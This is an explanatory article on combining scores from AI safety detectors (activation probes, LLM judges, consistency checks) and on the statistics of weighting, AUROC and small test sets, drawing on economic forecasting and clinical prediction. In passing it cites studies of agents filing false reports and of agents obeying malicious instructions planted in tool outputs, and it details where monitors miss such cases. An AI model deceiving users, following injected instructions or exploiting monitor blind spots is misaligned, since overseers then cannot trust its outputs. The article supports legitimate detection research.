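# Why learned weights for combining safety detectors often fail, and when they work

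## Detector scores and the three ways to combine them

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, mislead their users or carry out harmful instructions, and this is not always apparent from the text of the output. Developers therefore run detectors, which are procedures that score how likely an AI output is to be deceptive, false, unsafe or anomalous. No detector is reliable on every model and task, so developers often run several on the same output, called an ensemble. The scores must be reduced to one before anyone can use them to decide whether to block a reply or call in a human reviewer. A developer can average the scores, learn a weight for each one from labelled examples, or use only the best detector. Forecasters and psychologists debated the same choice long before language models existed.

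### One answer, three detectors

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot for the highest safe daily dose of a drug, and the chatbot replies with a figure. The developer wants to know whether the figure is made up.

One option is a probe, a small classifier that scores the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes probes as the most commonly proposed technique for detecting deception. Another option is a judge, a second language model that grades the answer. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, show the judge the question and the proposed answer, allow it to reply only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", and score these replies as 1, 0 and 0.5. The developer can also run a consistency check, which asks the chatbot the same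 question many times and measures how much the answers disagree, because invented answers tend to change between tries. Bouchard and Chauhan generate 15 extra answers per question and compare them with the original, either by counting exact matches or by using a language-inference model to estimate how likely each extra answer is to contradict the original.

These detectors need different levels of access to the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors of hallucination (fluent but false output) into black-box methods, which use only the text; gray-box methods, which also use the probabilities the model gave to its words; and white-box methods, which use the model's internals. The judge and the consistency check are black-box, and the probe is white-box. Across the paper's 16 detectors and 17 datasets, more access raised the best attainable performance but did not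 guarantee a robust gain.

The detectors also fail on different cases, which is the main reason to combine them. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested the model Qwen3 4B on trivia questions. For many questions, including ones it got wrong, the model's repeated answers agreed completely, so a consistency check cannot separate the wrong answers from the right ones. A probe gave these answers a wide range of scores, often scoring the wrong ones higher.

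### The three rules

Let there be m detectors, and let z₁, z₂, …, zₘ be their scores for one case, on a common scale and with higher values meaning more suspicion. Equal weights is the plain average:

score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) / m

Learned weights replaces the constant 1/m with numbers fitted to a calibration set, the labelled examples that a developer uses to rescale scores, fit weights, pick detectors or set a threshold:

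score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

Selection keeps only the detector that scored best on the calibration set:

score = zⱼ, where j is that detector

All three methods compute a weighted sum of the detector scores. With three detectors, equal weighting uses (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), selection uses a vector such as (1, 0, 0), and learned weights can take any values, such as (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Selection also uses labels to choose its weights, so it can pick the wrong detector when labels are few.

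There are two standard ways to learn the weights. Logistic regression models the probability that a case is bad as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₘzₘ)))

and chooses the b's that make the observed labels most likely. Nothing stops a coefficient from coming out negative, and with few examples a useful detector can get a negative coefficient merely because it overlaps with another one. The alternative is a weighted average in which no weight is below zero and the weights sum to 1. Bouchard and Chauhan search over such weights for the set that best ranks the labelled answers, and then pick a threshold. In a variant they tune weights and threshold together. They also tried logistic regression, and report in a footnote that most of the individual detectors beat it.

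Some methods fall between selection and weighting. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) builds an ensemble of probes step by step, each time adding the probe that most improves results on validation data. The same probe can be added more than once, so a probe added in three of ten steps has a weight of 0.3. On Qwen3-4B, this raised the mean macro-F1 from 80.7 for a single probe to 85.4. Macro-F1 is a measure of classification accuracy that counts the good and bad classes equally.

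Equal weighting loses accuracy when the ensemble contains a dominant detector, one so much better than the others that averaging them in makes the combined score worse. Learned weights can adapt to a dominant detector, but they introduce estimation error, the accuracy lost by fitting weights to a finite sample.

### Why raw scores cannot be averaged

A probe's raw output might run from −6 to 6, while the judge returns one of three values and the consistency check stays between 0 and 1. In a plain average of such numbers the probe decides nearly everything. The invented figures below show two answers, first with raw scores and then after standardisation, which subtracts each detector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. (The means here are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, the standard deviations 2, 0.3 and 0.25.)

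| | Probe | Judge | Consistency check | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, raw | 2.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Answer B, raw | −0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Answer A, standardised | 1.0 | −0.67 | −0.8 | −0.16 |
| Answer B, standardised | −0.25 | 2.67 | 2.4 | 1.61 |

The raw average ranks A as more suspicious, although the judge and the consistency check both score B near the top of their scales. Standardising the scores reverses the order. This requires no labels, because a developer can compute the means and standard deviations from any set of ordinary outputs.

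Rescaling the scores leaves two faults in place. A detector that runs backwards still does so afterwards, and a detector whose scores hardly vary has its noise stretched to the same spread as the other detectors' signal. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found both faults when it tested six hallucination detectors on small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the six gave slightly higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to false ones. Two of those three, a judge and a method that checks claims against retrieved documents, also returned nearly the same score for every answer. Only labels can reveal a backwards detector, so even equal weighting requires a few labeled examples as a check.

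The other remedy is to map each score to a probability, for instance with a logistic regression that has a single input:

pⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aⱼ + bⱼsⱼ)))

where sⱼ is the raw score. This needs labels, two fitted numbers per detector. In return it corrects the direction, since bⱼ comes out negative for a backwards detector, and it flattens a useless detector towards a constant. An average of such probabilities has equal weights in name but has already learned something about how good each detector is. The probe of Phillips and colleagues goes through both steps: it standardises the activations, then fits a logistic regression whose output is the probability that the answer is correct.

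### AUROC and recall

The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Chance performance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold.

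An alarm needs a threshold. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of bad cases the detector catches when the threshold lets at most, say, 5% of good cases trigger an alarm. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most bad cases when the allowed false-positive rate is very low. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for false reports by AI agents on 37 runs with such a report and 295 without. Its AUROC was 0.979, but with a threshold that 1% of harmless turns exceeded, it caught only 19% of the bad runs. It caught 57% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

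Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a probe that predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold fixed beforehand for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 bad cases. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compared single runs, while the false-alarm rate applied to tasks of ten runs each. A 5% chance of a false alarm per run grows to 40% over ten independent runs, so keeping false alarms to 5% of tasks requires a far stricter threshold.

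AUROC and recall at a low false-positive rate can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory test on another dataset, Gao trained a detector for performance at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. So weights tuned for AUROC are not always the best for an alarm.

### How little a small test set can tell

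With 20 bad and 200 good cases there are 4,000 pairs to compare, which sounds like plenty. But the same 20 bad cases appear in all of them, and if a few happen to be easy ones, thousands of comparisons shift together. The Hanley-McNeil formula puts a number on this. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, writes the squared standard error of an AUROC of A as a sum with one part for each class:

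SE² ≈ [A²(1 − A) / (1 + A)] / n(bad) + [A(1 − A)² / (2 − A)] / n(good)

For A = 0.85 with 20 bad and 200 good cases, the bad cases contribute 0.00293 to the variance and the good ones 0.00008. The standard error is about 0.055, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.96. The formula assumes a typical shape for the curve, but Nicholls tested it on forty drug-screening datasets against a method that uses the actual scores and found close agreement. The two largest discrepancies were in datasets with only 8 and 16 cases in the smaller class.

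A second detector with an AUROC of 0.82 on those 220 cases can't be reliably distinguished from the first. Because both detectors score the same cases, their errors partly cancel, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. But even if the two estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.036, which is larger than the difference of 0.03. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given gap in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*. Distinguishing an AUROC of 0.80 from 0.82 takes between 909 and 3,709 cases in each class, depending on how strongly the two tests correlate and whether their scores are continuous. Distinguishing 0.80 from 0.84 takes 225 to 919.

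Collecting more of the plentiful class hardly reduces the standard error. In the example, doubling the good cases to 400 leaves it at about 0.054, while doubling the bad cases to 40 lowers it to 0.039. The same limit applies to learned weights, since they are fitted on only 20 bad cases. Bad cases are usually the scarce class, but on the science questions in Cherif's benchmark the small models got 93% of the answers wrong, so correct answers were scarce. On the commonsense questions, one detector's AUROC of 0.932 was based on five bad cases, and the formula gives it a standard error of about 0.08.

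Recall estimates are even less precise. A recall of 50% at a 5% false-positive rate, measured on 20 bad and 200 good cases, has a standard error of about 12 percentage points by Nicholls's formula. Most of that error again comes from the bad cases. Good cases matter for setting the threshold. Gao shows that certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent good cases, which don't test whether the detector catches bad ones.

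### What makes a comparison fair

All three rules should get the same calibration set for everything they fit, including the scale, the weights, the choice of detector and the threshold. The results should come from fresh cases, and nobody should use them to pick a rule or a detector. Gao applies this strictly, fitting and calibrating on separate data, freezing every choice, and using the test set only once. Bouchard and Chauhan use a less demanding method, five-fold cross-validation. They tune the weights on four fifths of the answers, score the remaining fifth, and repeat until they have scored every fifth.

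Hindsight most often enters when a study reports its "best single detector". If five detectors all have a true AUROC of 0.85 and are measured with independent errors of 0.055, the best of them will show about 0.91 on average, purely by luck. A study that picks its best detector from the test results therefore credits selection with knowledge that no developer would have had. Cherif similarly flips the three backwards detectors using the same data on which it reports their scores.

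Fitting the weights on the same data used to train a detector can also bias them. Phillips and colleagues split each dataset's 1,000 questions into 700 for training, 150 for calibration and 150 for testing, and combined a probe with a consistency score by logistic regression. They fitted both the probe and the weights on the same 700 answers. A probe performs better on answers it was trained on than on new ones, so the regression is liable to give it too much weight. They acknowledge this bias but call it mild because they constrained both fits strongly. Across four models and three datasets, the combined score had a higher AUROC than the better of its two inputs in 5 of 12 model-dataset pairs. This standard is harsh because the better input is picked in hindsight, and with only 150 test answers per pair, many of the gaps are within the noise. The largest gap, which is harder to dismiss,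 was for Ministral 8B on medical questions, where the consistency score alone reached 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the combined score 0.628. This is what one would expect if the regression had given the probe too much weight.

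## Economic forecasts: why estimated weights lose to the simple average

Economists have combined forecasts for more than fifty years, and their problem is simpler than combining detectors. Forecasts and outcomes are numbers on the same scale, so they need no standardising, and past outcomes serve as the labels. Economists usually measure accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. For an unbiased forecast, one whose errors average zero, this equals the variance of the errors.

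### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1906 Francis Galton visited a competition to guess the weight of an ox, and the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the actual weight (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022, *Forecast combinations*). In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to find the weights on two forecasts that give the smallest error, and showed that the combination with those weights is in general more accurate than either forecast. Wallis (2011) remarks in *Combining Forecasts* that this may have seemed counterintuitive, since it means that adding a less accurate forecast can help. It helps because the errors of the two forecasts partly cancel.

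The best weights depend on the variances and correlation of the forecasts' errors. Forecasters have to estimate these from past errors, and the estimated weights often did worse than a simple average. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues reported in 1982 that the simple average outperformed the individual methods in a forecasting competition with 1,001 data series. Robert Clemen's 1989 review, with over 200 items in its bibliography, found that simple averages often beat more complex combinations. Consensus Economics, a company that collects and sells combined forecasts, uses simple averages, according to *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025).

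In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004), the economists James Stock and Mark Watson forecast economic growth from quarterly data covering 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. They built a forecast from each predictor and then combined the forecasts in various ways. The individual forecasts were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than an autoregressive benchmark, which predicts growth only from its own past. The combinations often beat the benchmark. The most successful ones, such as the mean, depended least on how well each forecast had done recently. Stock and Watson used the name "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones.

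It is puzzling that estimated weights lose to the simple average. A fitting procedure could choose equal weights, so someone who knew the best weights could never do worse than the average. The procedure is also only a least-squares regression with a few coefficients, and Elliott and Liao point out that such regressions usually work very well.

### What a wrong weight costs

Take two unbiased forecasts with errors e₁ and e₂, error variances σ₁² and σ₂², correlation ρ and covariance c = ρσ₁σ₂. A weight of w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second gives the combined error

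e(w) = w·e₁ + (1 − w)·e₂

Let D be the variance of e₁ − e₂, which is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c. It measures how far apart the two forecasts tend to be. Minimising the variance of e(w) gives Bates and Granger's optimal weight, and with it the lowest error that any weight can reach:

w* = (σ₂² − c) / D

V* = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / D

At w* the combined error is uncorrelated with e₁ − e₂. If some correlation were left, a small shift of weight from one forecast to the other would reduce the error further, and w* would not be the best weight. Any other weight gives the error e(w*) plus (w − w*)(e₁ − e₂). These two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

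V(w) = V* + (w − w*)²D

The penalty for a wrong weight therefore grows with the square of the error in the weight, so a small error adds very little. The penalty is also proportional to D, so the weights hardly matter when the forecasts nearly agree. For equal weights the penalty is (½ − w*)²D, which simplifies to (σ₂² − σ₁²)²/(4D). This is zero if the two forecasts are equally accurate, whatever their correlation.

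### What it costs to fit a weight

To learn w from n past cases, a forecaster can regress e₂ on e₂ − e₁. The slope of that regression is the weight, because e₂ = w(e₂ − e₁) + e(w) holds for any w. By the standard formula, the variance of an estimated slope is about the residual variance divided by n times the variance of the regressor, here V*/(nD). The expected penalty is this variance times D, and D cancels:

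expected cost of fitting ≈ V*/n

With K forecasts there are K − 1 free weights, and the cost is about (K − 1)V*/n. So seven forecasts and 100 past cases mean a loss of about 6% from estimation error. Fitting a single weight pays when V*/n is smaller than the penalty for equal weights, which happens when

n > V* / [(½ − w*)²D]

Two invented pairs of forecasts show how widely this number can vary. In each pair, the errors have a correlation of 0.6 and the better forecast has an error variance of 1.

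| | Variances 1 and 1.2 | Variances 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the better forecast | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Error with the best weight | 0.867 | 0.98 |
| Error with equal weights | 0.879 | 1.17 |
| Error of the better forecast alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Error with a weight fitted on 20 cases | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Past cases needed before fitting pays | 77 | 5 |

When two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.2, knowing the best weight exactly would cut the error by just over 1% compared with equal weights. A fitted weight needs 77 past cases, or 19 years of quarterly forecasts, before it can be expected to achieve any of that gain. Using only the better forecast would be a much bigger mistake than using equal weights.

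With variances of 1 and 2, equal weights perform badly, worse than the better forecast alone. Fitted weights beat the average with very few past cases, but they need about 56 to beat the better forecast alone, because the optimum's error is only 0.02 lower. With 20 past cases and normally distributed errors, choosing the forecast with the better record picks the worse one about 3% of the time. Since the wrong choice doubles the error, the expected error of this selection is 1.03, practically the same as for the fitted weight.

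These results assume that the errors are independent from one period to the next and that their variances and correlation never change. V*/n is also a large-sample approximation. For normal errors the exact expected loss is V*/(n − 2), which moves the two break-even points to about 79 and 7. With K forecasts it is (K − 1)V*/(n − K), and the correction can be large. With seven forecasts and 20 past cases, the expected loss is 46% of V*, not the 30% that the approximation gives. These results are for squared error, so they are only a rough guide for a ranking measure such as AUROC.

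### Does estimation error account for the puzzle?

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argued that error in estimating the weights explains the puzzle. They simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous two values plus noise, and combined a forecast that uses only the latest value with one that uses only the value before it. When the best weight is one half, the simple average is already optimal, so fitting a weight can only add noise. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), who restate the result in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, show that the average's advantage is then roughly the mean squared difference between the simple average and the forecast with fitted weights. Smith and Wallis called the effect "not large" but sufficient to explain the puzzle.

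*How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?* (Stock and Watson, 2003) found that combined leading-indicator forecasts did somewhat better than an autoregressive benchmark. Smith and Wallis also reexamined an example from this earlier study of real forecasts, and concluded that the simple average's edge over fitted weights in that example had no practical significance.

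Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, reran one of Smith and Wallis's simulations a million times, fitting the weight on 30 observations in each run. When the forecasts were about equally accurate, the fitted weight gave an error variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weights did. This matches the V*/n rule, since 30 observations of the series yield 28 pairs of past errors, and 1/28 is 3.6%. When one forecast had an error variance of about 1.7 and the other about 2.8, the fitted weight gave an error variance of 1.67, compared with 1.77 for the simple average. In the setting where the forecasts differed most in accuracy, the fitted weight reduced the error by about 15%.

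The derivation above assumes that the fitted weight is unrelated to the new forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues also cover the case where the two are related, for example because the forecaster used the same data for both. A combination of unbiased forecasts can then be biased, by the covariance between the weight and the gap between the forecasts. Its variance also contains extra terms, so the fitted combination is not guaranteed to beat the average, or even the individual forecasts. In their simulations, the squared bias was always negligible. Nearly all the added error came from the variance of the fitted weight, so ignoring the relationship makes little difference in practice.

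### How much better weights can gain

Estimation error explains the puzzle only if the gain from perfect weights is small. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) examines how large that gain can be. Equal weights are exactly optimal whenever every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum, meaning that each forecast's error has the same covariance with the sum of all the errors. Many sets of forecasts meet this condition without being alike in every respect.

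Elliott then looked for the worst case for averaging, assuming that all forecasts are equally accurate, that no two errors are negatively correlated and that no optimal weight is negative. The first two assumptions fit the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists. Among 1,229 pairs of GDP growth forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, and error variances were mostly similar within a pair. Under all three assumptions, the average's error can exceed that of the optimal weights by at most 11% with three forecasts and 25% with four.

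The 11% gain arises when two forecasts have unrelated errors and the third is redundant, so that the best combination averages the two and ignores the third. Even then, a forecaster needs about 18 past cases before fitting the two free weights beats the simple average. Economists who read the same statistics rarely make unrelated errors. If the two useful forecasts have an error correlation of 0.4, the gain falls below 5% and the forecaster needs about 42 quarters of past data, more than ten years. Most pairs in the survey had correlations above 0.4.

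The gain can be large, however. With ten forecasts, some sets that meet Elliott's assumptions give the average more than twice the error of the best weights. In these sets, a few forecasts have unrelated errors and the rest are near copies of one another, so the copies outweigh the useful forecasts in the average. Elliott considers such sets somewhat unlikely in practice.

Elliott and Liao looked at typical gains as well as the worst ones. They split each forecast error into an unforeseeable shock shared by all forecasters and the forecaster's own noise. Reweighting can reduce only the noise, so a large shared shock makes every gain smaller in relative terms. When they drew random correlation matrices that satisfied Elliott's restrictions, with the shock and the noise equally large, the great majority gave gains below 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 past cases, nearly all the gains were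 smaller than the error that fitting the weights was expected to add, and with 200 cases, 90% of them were still smaller.

Survey data from real forecasters support the results from random matrices. Elliott took every group of three forecasters with at least 15 quarters in common, 9,015 groups in total, fitted weights on the first two thirds of each record and tested them on the rest. The simple average beat the fitted weights in 64% of the groups. Elliott and Liao required more than 40 shared quarters, which left 6,648 groups, and the average won in only about half of them. The longer records may explain the difference, since they should help fitted weights, but the two studies also cover different years. The groups are far from independent, since the same people and the same recessions appear in thousands of them, so the percentages are less precise than the number of groups suggests.

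Even where equal weights are the best available, they can waste information. Wallis, developing a point of Granger's, considers forecasters who all see one public signal and each see a private one. Suppose there are three forecasters and every signal has an error variance of 1. Each forecast then has an error variance of 0.50, and their average has one of 0.33. Someone who saw all four signals could reach 0.25. The average falls short because it gives the public signal half the total weight, when a quarter would be right. By symmetry, no other weights on the three forecasts that sum to one do better. Adding the public signal as a fourth forecast with a negative weight corrects this, with 1.5 on the average and −0.5 on the public signal. Christopher Crowe estimated a related correction for published consensus forecasts in 38 countries and found that it would have reduced the root mean squared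 error for 2007 and 2008 by about 5%.

### When one forecast is enough

A forecast encompasses a rival when adding the rival would not improve it, so the best weight on the rival is zero. In the notation above, forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 when c = σ₁², or equivalently when the correlation ρ equals σ₁/σ₂. This correlation is 0.71 for variances of 1 and 2, and 0.91 for variances of 1 and 1.2. At higher correlations, the best weight on the worse forecast is negative.

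One can test for encompassing by regressing e₁ on e₁ − e₂. The slope is the best weight on forecast 2, so a slope near zero means that forecast 2 adds nothing. This is hard to judge from a short record. In the example with variances 1 and 2, the true slope is 0.12, but its standard error is about 0.19 with 20 cases, and it takes about 220 cases for the slope to be two standard errors from zero. However, wrongly dropping the worse forecast does little harm in this example, because it raises the error variance by only 0.02.

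*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) argues that much of the puzzle comes from ignoring the difference between two kinds of problem. In combining for adaptation, one candidate is about as good as any combination, and the aim is to match it without knowing which one it is. In combining for improvement, the right combination would beat every candidate. In one of the paper's examples, one forecast comes from the correct model and the other is the average of past outcomes. If the predictable part of the outcome varies as much as the noise, the simple average of the two forecasts ends up with 25% more error than the correct model, and a longer record doesn't close the gap.

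The two aims also differ in how much extra loss a method incurs relative to its target. This extra loss is of order log(K)/T for matching the best of K forecasts over T periods, and of order K·log(1 + T/K)/T for matching the best mixture when T is larger than K². For five forecasts and 100 periods, these expressions are 0.016 and 0.15. They leave out unknown constants, so the ratio is only indicative, but it shows why a method that searches for the ideal mixture can do badly when a single good forecast would be enough. These bounds hold for the best possible method in the worst case, without assuming that the forecasts are unbiased or the errors stable.

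Qian and colleagues also doubt that the simple average is as robust as its reputation suggests. Economists usually screen out poor models before combining forecasts, and professional forecasters will have done some screening before answering a survey. The remaining forecasts are of similar quality, and equal weights do well under that condition. Adding one poor or redundant forecast can change the average's performance substantially. Qian and colleagues suspect publication bias too, because people tend not to dwell on the simple average when it does badly.

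### Differences too small to detect

Researchers often report that learned weights "do not outperform" the average, but sometimes they mean only that a statistical test found no difference. Frazier and colleagues show how weak such tests are. They simulated forecasts for which the best weight was 0.25, then fitted the weight on half of each sample and tested it on the other half. At every sample size below 1,000, the test failed more than half the time to detect that equal weighting was worse.

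In the example with variances 1 and 1.2, suppose a researcher knew the best weight exactly and only wanted to show that it beats equal weights. The difference in mean squared error is 0.011, while the difference in squared error on a single case has a standard deviation of about 0.2. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 2,400 test cases, or 600 years of quarterly data.

A weak test explains why so many comparisons find no significant difference, but not why the average had the smaller error in 64% of Elliott's groups, because the test does not affect which error is smaller.

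Frazier and colleagues trace the problem to the usual practice of fitting the forecasting models first and the weights afterwards. They recommend estimating both in one step, so that each model's parameters suit the combination, and report that this removed the puzzle in an example with daily stock returns. The method requires access to the models, so it doesn't work for combining economists' survey answers.

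### When the best weights change

Stock and Watson thought their result was hard to explain with a theory that assumes conditions stay the same. The ranking of their individual forecasts kept changing, and a forecast that had recently done well did not reliably do well over the next few years. Elliott and Liao note that a regression over a long record estimates the average of the best weights over that record, which may differ from the best weights today. Using only recent data brings that average closer to today's best weights but leaves fewer observations, so estimation error grows.

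For the pair with variances 1 and 2, a forecaster with an unlimited record would learn the weight of 0.88 perfectly. If the two forecasts then swapped variances, most of the weight would be on the worse one, and the combined error would rise from 0.98 to 1.75. Equal weights give an error of 1.17 both before and after the swap, while the learned weight averages 1.37 over equally long periods on either side of it. No amount of earlier data prevents this loss, so it is a different problem from estimation error.

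Data from the euro area fit this account. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues (2013) compared many ways of combining forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. For growth and unemployment, only a few methods beat the simple average. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but Qian and colleagues report that the gains became unclear when the evaluation included a period of financial crisis.

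### Compromises between fitted and equal weights

Bates and Granger suggested a simpler method, which ignores the correlations and weights each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. When errors are positively correlated, this gives the more accurate forecast a weight between one half and the optimum. For variances of 1 and 2, that weight is 0.67, and the combined forecast has an error of 1.04 if the variances are known. Smith and Wallis supported this advice, and the results from Claeskens and colleagues show why. With two equally accurate forecasts, inverse-variance weights had an error of 1.034, against 1.032 for equal weights and 1.067 for fully fitted ones. In the setting where one forecast was much better, inverse-variance weights did almost as well as fully fitted ones, with an error of 1.675 against 1.672.

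Shrinkage moves the fitted weight ŵ part of the way back to equality:

shrunken weight = ½ + s(ŵ − ½)

Here s = 0 gives equal weights and s = 1 gives the fitted weight. B is the penalty for using equal weights, (½ − w*)²D, and C is the penalty for fitting, V*/n. The expected penalty for the shrunken weight is (1 − s)²B + s²C. It is lowest at s = B/(B + C), where it equals BC/(B + C), less than either B or C. At the break-even sample size, where B = C, the best s is one half and the expected penalty is half that of either extreme.

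With variances of 1 and 1.2 and 20 past cases, the best s is about 0.2 and gives an error of 0.876, barely below the 0.879 of equal weights. With variances of 1 and 2, the best s is about 0.8 and reduces the error to 1.02, from 1.03 with the fitted weight. But B depends on the unknown best weight, so the forecaster must also estimate s or set it by judgement. Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly proposed two ways of estimating s from the data in 1990.

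Elliott and Liao's simulations, the most recent test, compare shrinkage with a method that averages every subset of at least three forecasts and keeps the subset whose average had the lowest past error. The figures below are mean squared errors for eight forecasts and 100 past cases. In the first row, one of the eight forecasts is superfluous. In the second, only two are useful, and the other six have nearly the same errors as one another.

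| | Best weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Shrinkage | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven useful forecasts | 1.143 | 1.156 | 1.230 | 1.155 | 1.214 |
| Two useful forecasts | 1.500 | 1.735 | 1.614 | 1.702 | 1.530 |

Shrinkage did slightly better than the simple average in both rows, but its weights stayed so close to equal that it missed most of the possible gain from fitting in the second row. Subset averaging was excellent when most forecasts were redundant. When nearly all were useful, it lost much of the simple average's advantage, because searching through many subsets also produces estimation error. The simulation somewhat favours subset averaging, since the best weights in every row are the average of a subset.

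In the survey data, Elliott's earlier version of subset averaging was the least likely of the three methods to come last. It did so in 12% of the groups, compared with 29% for the simple average and 59% for fitted weights. The simple average came first most often, in 45% of the groups.

Another option is to require positive weights that sum to one, as Bouchard and Chauhan did in the search for their detectors' weights. This prevents the accidental negative weights that overlapping forecasts can get. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone, in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, found that with this constraint optimal weighting remained workable for euro-area growth and inflation even with many forecasters. But the constraint would also rule out the negative weight that corrects for shared public information.

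Qian and colleagues propose treating the simple average as one more candidate. Their method first builds several combinations, some aiming for the best mixture and others for the best single forecast. It then weights these combinations and the simple average by how well each has predicted so far. This last step is combining for adaptation, which adds only a small error of order log(K)/T, where K is now the small number of candidates. The weight shifts towards the simple average if that is best, and towards a fitted combination if that is much better. Qian and colleagues report that this avoids the large losses from estimation error and largely solves the puzzle. The method still relies on past performance to weight the candidates, so a sudden change in conditions can leave it with poor weights for a while.

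## Clinical and admissions predictions: when the choice of weights hardly matters

Psychologists predicting psychiatric diagnoses and students' grades reached a result similar to the economists'. Their problem is closer than the economists' to combining detectors, because the predictors are test scores in different units and need standardising. They usually measure success by the correlation between prediction and outcome, which rewards a good ranking much as AUROC does.

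In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with statistical formulas based on the same information. The formulas were at least as accurate as the clinicians in every study. Robyn Dawes later asked how much of this success came from the weights in the formulas. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) defines a proper linear model as one whose weights are fitted to predict the outcome as well as possible. The weights in an improper linear model are chosen another way, such as by intuition, at random or by setting them all equal.

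### Random and equal weights against experts

Dawes first reported the experiment in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), and published it with Bernard Corrigan in 1974. It used data from earlier studies:

- Clinical psychologists judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire.
- Graduate students at Illinois, and later at Oregon, predicted the first-year grades of 90 Illinois psychology students from ten measures, including aptitude tests, college grades and ratings by peers.
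- Oregon's admissions committee rated applicants whom the faculty rated again years later. The models had three predictors for 111 students: an entrance exam, college grades and the selectivity of the college.
- Laboratory subjects estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness. The experimenters had computed the values with a formula.

For each dataset, Dawes and Corrigan built 10,000 models with random weights. They standardised the predictors, set every sign in advance so that a higher score predicted a higher outcome, and drew only the size of each weight at random. The table shows the correlations between the predictions and the true outcome.

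| | Judges (average) | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new data | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

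Random weights did at least as well as the average judge in every row, and equal weights did better still. Before this experiment, Dawes had believed that experts follow sound principles but apply them inconsistently, because a linear model fitted to an expert's judgements usually predicts the outcome better than the expert does. But random weights did about as well as these models, so the experts' weights had no special merit. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant variables but bad at combining them.

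The comparison between equal and fitted weights is less one-sided. The two rows on grades use the same 90 students, so they are one test of the weights. Equal weights led by 0.03, which is small compared with the standard error of about 0.07 for a correlation of 0.60 on 90 students. For the faculty ratings, Dawes fitted the weights on half of the 111 students and tested them on the other half, where a correlation of 0.38 has a standard error of about 0.12. The psychiatric dataset is the only large one, with 78 patients per predictor. Fitted weights explained 21% of the variance in diagnosis in that dataset, and equal weights explained 12%.

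In the 1972 report, Dawes called it anomalous that equal weights sometimes beat fitted ones, and attributed this to too few observations per predictor. In the 1979 article, he used simulations by several researchers to give a rule of thumb that fitted weights may need as many as 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal weights on new cases. This break-even sample size is like the one for economic forecasts. For five detectors, it would mean 75 to 100 labelled examples, and probably more when few of them are bad cases.

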